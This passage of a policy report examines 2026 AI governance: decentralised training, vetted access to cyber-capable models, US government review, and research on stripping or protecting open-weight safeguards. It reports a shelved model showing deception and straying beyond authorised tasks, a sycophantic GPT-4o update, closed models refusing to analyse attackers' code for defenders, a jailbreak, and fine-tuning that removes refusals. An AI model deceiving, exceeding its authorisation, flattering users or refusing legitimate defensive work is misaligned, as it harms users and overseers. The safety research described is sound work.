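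The dispute did not endanger Covenant-72B, because the weights were already public. Members of an open project who lose an argument can usually copy the code and weights and continue separately, which programmers call forking. This option protects dissenters in ordinary software, where a few volunteers with laptops can carry on, but in AI they also need chips. Someone who disagreed with Marin's data mixture could copy the rest of the project but would need to find their own hardware to replace its 768 GB200 chips.

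### Stopping a run or withdrawing a model

The operator of a supercomputer can stop a run by ending the project's access. Runs over the internet can also depend on a single service or company. Covenant-72B relied on one validator and on storage from the company Cloudflare, and Pluralis controls the program that admits machines to its network. If either company had shut down its service, the run using it would probably have stopped until somebody replaced the service. Contributors can also slow a run by leaving. Covenant-72B's organisers had to lengthen the training schedule because fewer people than expected took part.

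Volunteer projects, like companies, cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Pluralis is working on a possible exception, in which volunteers train and run a model together but none of them can extract all the weights. The model would stop working if everyone who held a part of it left, so the group could in principle withdraw it. For the 2026 run, however, Pluralis also hosted the services that saved copies of the model, so the volunteers had to trust the company.

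### Governance concerns and replies

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (July 2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan warned that these methods could weaken controls that depend on large data centres. They distinguished two practices that people often confuse. In what they call distributed training, one company spreads a training run over several of its own sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Decentralised training uses computing power from a community and has no central coordinator. They noted that no project was fully decentralised by this strict definition when they wrote.

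Kryś and colleagues' main concern about community projects is that nobody may be able to switch off a dangerous model. An open-weight model usually needs a data centre to serve many users, so authorities can still find and stop the largest services. A network of thousands of private machines might have no central point where authorities could intervene. Kryś and colleagues also expect these projects to spread advanced capabilities, especially if companies such as Meta stop publishing weights.

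Both practices could also help a developer hide a run from regulators. To avoid a legal compute threshold, a developer could divide its training among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a modest job. Frequent traffic between the sites would normally reveal the arrangement, but INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a secretive developer could wait longer or vary the timing. Cloud companies might detect the pattern if they shared information about their customers.

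One reply is that training runs over the internet are still small. Kryś and colleagues themselves say that a developer needs just as many chips wherever it puts them, and that central labs can quickly adopt any method that works. They therefore expect the large companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful. Covenant-72B supports this view because it used machines with eight B200s, which are expensive and sold by few suppliers. Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on consumer graphics cards, which are harder to control, but it is far less capable. Epoch AI is more cautious and expects internet runs to follow the leaders at some distance, which would mean regulators could rely on controlling data centres only for models above a certain size.

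Supporters can also point out that open projects leave unusually good public records. Anyone can inspect Marin's data choices and failed experiments, and Covenant AI published checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). These records show what happened more clearly than who took part. Covenant's count of 70 participants is a minimum, because it comes from blockchain identities that can change hands. A developer trying to evade the law would not publish anything, so regulators can learn little from Marin's openness about the case that worries Kryś and colleagues most.

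The same paper lists benefits of decentralised AI. Organisations could help train a model on private records without handing them over, and collectively owned models could reduce the power of a few companies. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall. They recommend comparing the risk it adds with existing risks. This comparison currently favours tolerating it, because people can already download open-weight models much stronger than Covenant-72B.

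### The case for a research commons

Konwinski wants a shared research organisation, or commons, that is much larger than today's community projects and has enough computing power to work on the most advanced models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it, and scientists from many institutions would use it. He argues that researchers currently often have to join a secretive lab to do such work. He also thinks broad participation makes AI safer, because more people can find mistakes, as they have in medicine and aviation.

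His template is the internet, which grew from open standards that anyone could use without permission. The comparison has a weakness, because a communication standard costs almost nothing to copy once it is written, while a leading AI model soon falls behind and has to be replaced by an expensive successor.

Konwinski does not give a budget, but the cost depends heavily on how ambitious the effort is. At $2–3 per H100-hour, the compute for Marin's latest model would cost about $3.5–5.2 million. A training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about 200 times as much, not counting experiments, failed runs and salaries. A commons with a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 research budget would need $1.9 billion a year, more than 60 times the yearly average Ai2 receives from its National Science Foundation and Nvidia award.

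He accepts that a commons could not match the largest labs' spending, and hopes that a smaller budget would push researchers towards ideas the labs overlook. DeepSeek's memory-saving methods are an encouraging example, but the central labs produced most of the major advances. The case for a commons is stronger if its purpose is to study powerful models and train new scientists, since neither requires it to be first.

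The idea has some organised support. Konwinski reports that at a 2026 meeting called Open Frontier, researchers from universities and companies resolved to build a commons. Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backs calls for the United States to develop more open models. Konwinski also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Databricks, which sells services for running open models.

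A commons would also need a way to decide which models to train and when a model is too dangerous to publish. Konwinski criticises Anthropic for assuming that it was entitled to make such decisions, but does not explain who would make them in the commons. At Marin, a small staff makes them, which works partly because outsiders who dislike the result have lost nothing. If a commons spent billions of dollars of public money, taxpayers and the scientists whose projects were turned down would have a stronger claim to be heard.

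## Who gets access to the strongest models, and who decides

A central lab usually releases a strong model in stages, first to its own staff, then to selected outsiders and finally to the public. Labs used to decide the timing largely by themselves. In 2026 the US government began to intervene, mainly because the newest models had become very good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them.

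### Internal use and the decision to release

While a model is internal, the lab decides which employees may use it and which tests it has to pass. Outsiders may not know the model exists, and so may be unable to contest these decisions. Government testers are a partial exception. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024 with the federal body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements cover testing and research, and Axios mentions no power to stop a release.

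A lab can also decide not to release a model. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's customers can use two other GPT-6.1 models, Sol and Terra, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

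Shelving a finished model costs a lab sales, which suggests that OpenAI took the results seriously. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the outcome, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell to the public but valuable to people who defend software. So on 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing and gave the model to 11 large organisations. They included Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source software for flaws that an attacker could exploit.

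Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the launch terms. The company promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. At those rates, a scan that read 200 million tokens and wrote 20 million would cost $7,500.

On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the new sectors. The company looked for organisations whose code was so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

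Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic declined to name the new members. The Financial Times identified two of them as NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Outsiders knew the general test for membership, but not who had applied or why Anthropic had turned anyone down. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access.

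A startup would rarely meet a test based on 100 million people. Some important open-source projects were left out too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, was not part of Glasswing. According to the security company Liverton Security, he complained that the first group omitted projects that the internet depends on.

Most open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, received reports of flaws instead of access to the model. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and sent maintainers the results. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, much less than the $100 million in usage credits. In August it added $35 million in Claude usage credits for organisations that help maintainers. Since October, projects have been able to sign up for free regular scans.

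### From invitations to applications

In August, Anthropic widened access to Mythos without letting more people give it instructions directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how security companies can run Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside their products. Their customers might receive a suggested fix for faulty code but could not ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, began to work the same way.

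On 6 October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to applicants through three tiers of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members moved into the highest tier. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Daybreak's predecessor gave verified defenders access to GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, and offered a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work. The table shows both companies' current tiers.

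| Tier | Who can apply | What approval adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, response to attacks, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised practice attacks and tools for carrying them out |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | High-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
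| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red members with separate approval | A specialised model for security work |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programs differ most in practice at the lowest tier. An independent researcher with Anthropic's Defense Access can use Mythos models, while a member of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue can use GPT-6.2 Astra only with the same safeguards as the general public, because OpenAI reserves reduced refusals on that model for Daybreak Red.

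Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals to show government identification and describe their work. Organisations also need basic security measures, such as replacing their API keys at least every seven days. A small testing firm without a well-known accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, has two certified testers and can supply a recent client reference or similar evidence. The program is much more open than Glasswing, which had no comparable route for small firms.

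Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government and sets no deadline. Rejected applicants may reapply to Anthropic after seven days. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

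OpenAI's criteria are less detailed. It considers an applicant's identity, intended use and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves the company a lot of room for judgement. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

Startups that sell security tools find both programmes harder to use. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product, and does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can give the model instructions. Daybreak is for internal use only, and OpenAI directs companies with outside customers to a partner programme. These limits make sense, because a reseller could otherwise pass a dangerous model on to anyone. They also protect the labs' own products and favour companies that got access early. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from April, while Anthropic's verification programme did not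 cover any Mythos model until October.

### How the US government became a second gatekeeper

Within weeks of Glasswing's launch, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials apparently worried that the wrong people would get access to the model's hacking capabilities. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

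No law gave the White House this power, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June and said it had first worked closely with the government.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the general public. Filters diverted risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

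On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. The company could not readily separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* calls this the first export-control measure aimed at specific AI models instead of chips.

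In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too.

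Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish evidence that others could use to check the company's account. But three days after the shutdown, about 100 cybersecurity leaders, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, called for the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders.

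The directive also helped a competitor. On 13 June, one day after the shutdown, Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 and cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig warned AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would be a heavy burden for a startup that serves thousands of customers through an API.

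US operators of critical systems were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber. By 21 August, Anthropic was using Mythos 5 again to scan code for business customers. In its June statement, the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The directive gave Anthropic few details it could challenge.

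### The voluntary review

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a more regular procedure, under which companies can give federal testers access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The review therefore comes before both vetted access and general release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* explains that participation is voluntary and that the order does not create a licensing system.

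Officials presented the finished framework to selected companies in August but did not publish it. During the review, a company must limit employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Several federal officials take part, so no single office is responsible. The test for dangerous hacking ability is classified, and the framework does not clearly define which models count as state of the art.

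Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test could help attackers measure their own tools. But secrecy also means a company may not know why officials consider its model dangerous. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal.

Central labs had more influence over the rules than smaller developers did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft and won the right to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference. Companies the White House had not invited did not know what the framework contained. Most have less advanced models and probably fall outside it, but a fast-growing startup cannot easily tell when it will be covered.

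Calling the review voluntary also understates the pressure to take part. Federal agencies buy AI services, fund research and enforce export controls. After the June directive, a lab has good reason to think that refusing a review could harm it more than a 30-day delay would.

The framework covers only closed models and rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Axios' sources gave no official reason for excluding open models, but two practical ones are plausible. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models and would be unlikely to hand them to US officials before release. The administration also wants American companies to compete with China, and a review that applied only to American open models could slow those companies down.

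Neither reason makes open models less dangerous. A review before publication matters more for open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards. Campus Technology predicted that the exclusion would become harder to defend as open models improved. Z.ai soon provided a test case by publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

### Whether defenders used the time

Anthropic argues that vetted access lets defenders fix flaws before attackers get an equally strong model. This works only if the right people get access and have enough time and staff to make the repairs. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks unaided.

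Glasswing's members found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 that they rated as high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

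Repairs were harder, even for rich companies. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes how dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met in mid-May to discuss how to handle Glasswing's findings, which the company struggled to fix fast enough. There is no public count of how many flaws the members have fixed in their own software, because companies often make such fixes quietly.

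The record for open-source software is better. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard's current version (Anthropic, 2026) and its list of findings.

| Open-source software scanned by Anthropic | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
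| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws since patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped sending reports.

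The backlog probably looks worse than it is, because some reports are wrong or trivial. Some maintainers ask Anthropic for its unchecked findings, and by May it had sent 1,129 of them. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity reports that curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. The developers rated six others low-severity and had yet to assess the remaining nine.

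Garrity's headline figure is that only 217 of the 37,966 findings had been fixed, while Anthropic's figure is 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to the method of counting. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have published a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The 629 figure is the better measure of repairs. Maintainers have not yet received most of the 37,966 findings, so comparing either figure with that total is unfair to them.

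KIberblick also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. That figure covers only the 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, that outside security firms had checked, and it counts duplicates as genuine. All three parties have something to sell: Anthropic its models, VulnCheck its vulnerability data, and KIberblick its own AI service for finding flaws.

Open-source maintainers have to read the vulnerability reports. Several asked Anthropic in spring to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities to be filed publicly, because too many were arriving. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company has too few people to check all of its findings.

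AI models can write patches, but not yet reliably enough to remove this bottleneck. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the reduced safeguards each company gives verified defenders. The models tried to fix six difficult, real vulnerabilities. They seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the software worked, and sometimes they only made a flaw harder to notice. The experiment did not include Mythos, which may do better.

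Anthropic's May update shows how much staffing affects patching. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model weaker than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November from the Mythos-led scans. The businesses could assign employees to the work, while the maintainers had to fit it around their other commitments. Small projects would probably benefit more from paid help with repairs than from access to a stronger model.

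When Anthropic launched a new programme for critical infrastructure in October, it admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). The head start still helped, because Mozilla's fixes alone protect many people and attackers would eventually have found some of these flaws. But the benefit went mainly to organisations with the resources to act on what the model found.

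### Dependence on a lab's permission

The main objection to vetted access is that it gives a few companies power over everyone else's work. Konwinski warns of a "permissioned frontier" and says that universities whose research made modern AI possible can barely use the best systems built on it. Anthropic's tiers help a university's security team but not scientists who want to study how the strongest models work, because applicants must show they need the model for security.

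Axios points out that selective access also lets the labs charge for dangerous abilities while keeping them from most people. Members who use these models to find flaws and build products may gain an advantage that others cannot match. The lab that picks the members also sells them computing time and, in Anthropic's case, competes with some of them.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether the restrictions are justified. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that Anthropic withheld the details of its findings and expected people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but that reason does not apply to the names of members or the number of applications it has rejected.

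Restrictions can also block defenders in an emergency. When hackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, American closed models refused to analyse the attackers' code. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 analysed it instead, reviewing more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. A team that was already verified might not have had this problem, but a company under attack cannot wait two weeks for approval, and even the two-day target for Defense Access may be too long. Open weights can be used without approval, which helps defenders in an emergency but also helps attackers.

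The October rules resolved part of the objection. Small firms and individuals can now see the criteria, and Anthropic has to explain less because applicants can judge their own chances. A refused applicant still cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body drawn from government and industry might eventually take over large security projects like it. Such a body could hear appeals and publish the number of refusals without releasing a dangerous model to everyone. It would also need to be independent of the White House, which in June cut off every user of two models without publicly explaining why.

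## Who is responsible for safeguards once others can change a model

A team that Anthropic or OpenAI turns down for vetted access can still download a strong open-weight model and change it. Several companies may then come between the original developer and the user, such as a host, an adapter that fine-tunes the model, and a seller that builds the final product. One company often fills several of these roles, and someone who runs a downloaded model privately fills all of them.

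### Which company can apply which safeguard

The developer of a closed model keeps some control at every stage because it chooses who hosts the model. Each company that uses an open-weight model decides for itself which safeguards to apply, subject to the licence and the law.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Original developer; adapters choose their own fine-tuning examples | The same, but adapters can also add material the developer left out |
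| Trained refusals | Original developer; adapters can change them only through its fine-tuning service | Original developer sets them; adapters can strengthen or remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Original developer or approved host; the final seller can add more | Host, adapter or final seller, if they choose to |
| Monitoring for misuse | Original developer or approved host sees the requests; the final seller knows its customers | Host and final seller, on their own services; nobody for private copies |
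| Account bans | Original developer can ban a seller; the seller can ban a user | Host and final seller, but a banned user can go elsewhere |
| Withdrawal | Original developer, for everyone at once | Host or seller can stop offering the model; nobody can recall the copies |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can trivially disable a filter published with it. Open weights therefore give startups more work as well as more control. A central lab monitors for abuse across all the products that use its API, but a startup that builds on downloaded weights has to do this itself or find a host that will.

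In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI withdrew the update and went back to an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

They add that long chains of modification make blame even harder to assign, because any participant can introduce a fault or a backdoor that the others pass on.

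A reasonable starting point is to hold each company responsible for the safeguards it is best placed to apply. The original developer decides what a model learns in pre-training and whether to publish the model. A company that adapts the model should test it again after fine-tuning, because even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can accidentally make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The company that sells the final product is usually the only one that knows whether its customers are children. None of these companies can monitor private copies, so protection against the most dangerous abilities depends heavily on whether the original developer's safeguards still work after others change the model.

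### How well trained refusals last

So far, refusals have not lasted against people who try to remove them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a complete, specific and convincing answer. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised this score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. This included the five models that had extra defences against tampering.

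The condition about general ability matters because some heavily altered models no longer refuse any request but have lost too much knowledge to be useful. An attacker has to take some care to avoid this damage, but the experiment suggests that doing so is only modestly difficult.

Published claims about new defences also warrant caution. Inventors often report that their defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps.

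Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone changes them. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an obviously malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it gave the model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The hacking results differ mainly because many hacking tasks look the same whether an attacker or a defender requests them. CAISI treats its results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone who hosts it can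 remove the refusals altogether.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Refusals only hide what a model knows, so some researchers are trying to keep models from learning dangerous information in the first place. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of them, they first removed text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8–9% of all documents, including many harmless ones. A gentler version had a small AI model recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

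The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training lasted. But the financial barrier is low, because that much fine-tuning takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model of this size, or roughly $20 of chip time. A larger model would cost more to fine-tune, and an attacker would also have to collect the text, which is probably the harder part.

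Filtering also has a more basic weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues included the missing information in a question, the filtered models could use it, so a model that can search the internet may find what its developer left out. Adding a second defence helped, but no combination they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

A newer paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), questions whether filtering makes relearning harder at all. The researchers rewrote the strictly filtered model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which left its answers unchanged but made it relearn faster. The table shows the model's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions after equal amounts of fine-tuning.

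| Model | Questions used in fine-tuning | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, weights rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |

Rewriting the weights removed the whole difference on questions the model was trained on and more than half of it on new ones. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering. Their evidence is limited, because they ran each test only three times and for 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study. Still, the evidence shows that a developer cannot certify a model as safe to publish merely because its training data contained nothing dangerous.

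Filtering also deprives legitimate users. A vaccine researcher needs the virology that a developer would like to keep from everyone else, and training a separate model for each group would be extremely expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a method called GRAM that produces many versions from one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, a software consultancy, and two work at Anthropic. GRAM works as follows:

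1. The developer adds small modules to every layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model trains on ordinary text, the shared part of the network learns as usual.
3. When it trains on virology text, the virology module always learns, but the shared part learns only some of the time (about half, in the main experiment). Most of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in the module.
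4. After training, the developer can delete the module, or switch it on only for approved customers.

In the main experiment, researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and 160 million tokens on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Each subject's module can be on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible versions. The researchers compared five of these with five separately trained models. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering and took a fifth as much training. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

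GRAM removed subjects more thoroughly than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the text by subject, which is closer to real conditions. An ordinary model would need 60% of its training to predict text on a removed subject as well as the GRAM model did, and 85% to match the filtered model. GRAM's figure is as high as 60% partly because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is general English and basic science.

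This work is promising but early. The test of whether an attacker could restore a deleted subject used about half a million tokens, 600 times fewer than the test in *Deep Ignorance*. The objection from Rosati and colleagues may also apply, since GRAM aims to reproduce the effects of filtering. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will. Some knowledge may be impossible to separate from the rest. Virology is a fairly distinct subject, but most of the knowledge needed to exploit a software flaw is also needed to repair one.

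Both organisations would benefit if GRAM succeeded. Anthropic could sell one model with different abilities switched on for different customers. AE Studio promotes the method as the basis of a national strategy, in which the United States would build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous abilities before release. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) suggests that the government fund such models by promising tens of billions of dollars, paid only on delivery, to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety. This would reward the one company in the chain that can build safeguards into the weights. For now, the government would struggle to write the safety standard, because researchers disagree about how to tell whether a safeguard will last.

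### The open-weights letter

By July 2026, the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models, including sanctions on labs it accused of distillation. The success of Kimi K3 led companies to organise in defence of open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Twenty-five companies and other organisations urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and asked for more computing power for startups and researchers in an open letter dated 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter later had 77 signatories, including Google and OpenAI, as PPC Land reported, but Anthropic did not sign.

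The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that openness may still make AI safer. Many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Defenders can have models comparable to those attackers use. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

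Anthropic published a reply by Amodei on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban on their use by American businesses would protect companies like his from competition, he wrote, but would not stop criminals or foreign governments. He proposed three other measures:

- The United States should not sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
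- It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected two of its claims about safety. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

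### Scrutiny, defence and the case against Anthropic's proposals

The signatories are right that open weights help researchers find problems. Hossain, O'Brien, Rosati and their colleagues all needed models they could change freely, and AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research. The signatories compare open models to open-source software, whose maintainers can publish a fix that users have good reason to install. But when a developer corrects a flaw in the next version of a model, someone who wants to misuse the old version will keep it. After several years of public research, there is still no reliable way to prevent people from removing a model's refusals.

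The evidence is mixed on whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse a break-in after closed models had refused. But attackers use open models too, and finding flaws is usually quicker than fixing them, as the backlog from Project Glasswing showed. Amodei's main example is biology, where he fears that a strong model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. His argument is plausible, but it rests on a forecast about future models. Whether openness favours defenders or attackers probably differs from field to field.

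Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that Anthropic opposes a ban but wants to prohibit everything that makes open models good. He asks why it matters whether a model gained dangerous abilities through distillation if mandatory tests can catch them. In his view, a crackdown on distillation only hurts cheaper competitors without improving safety. He also warns that compulsory testing could become expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has similarly warned of regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

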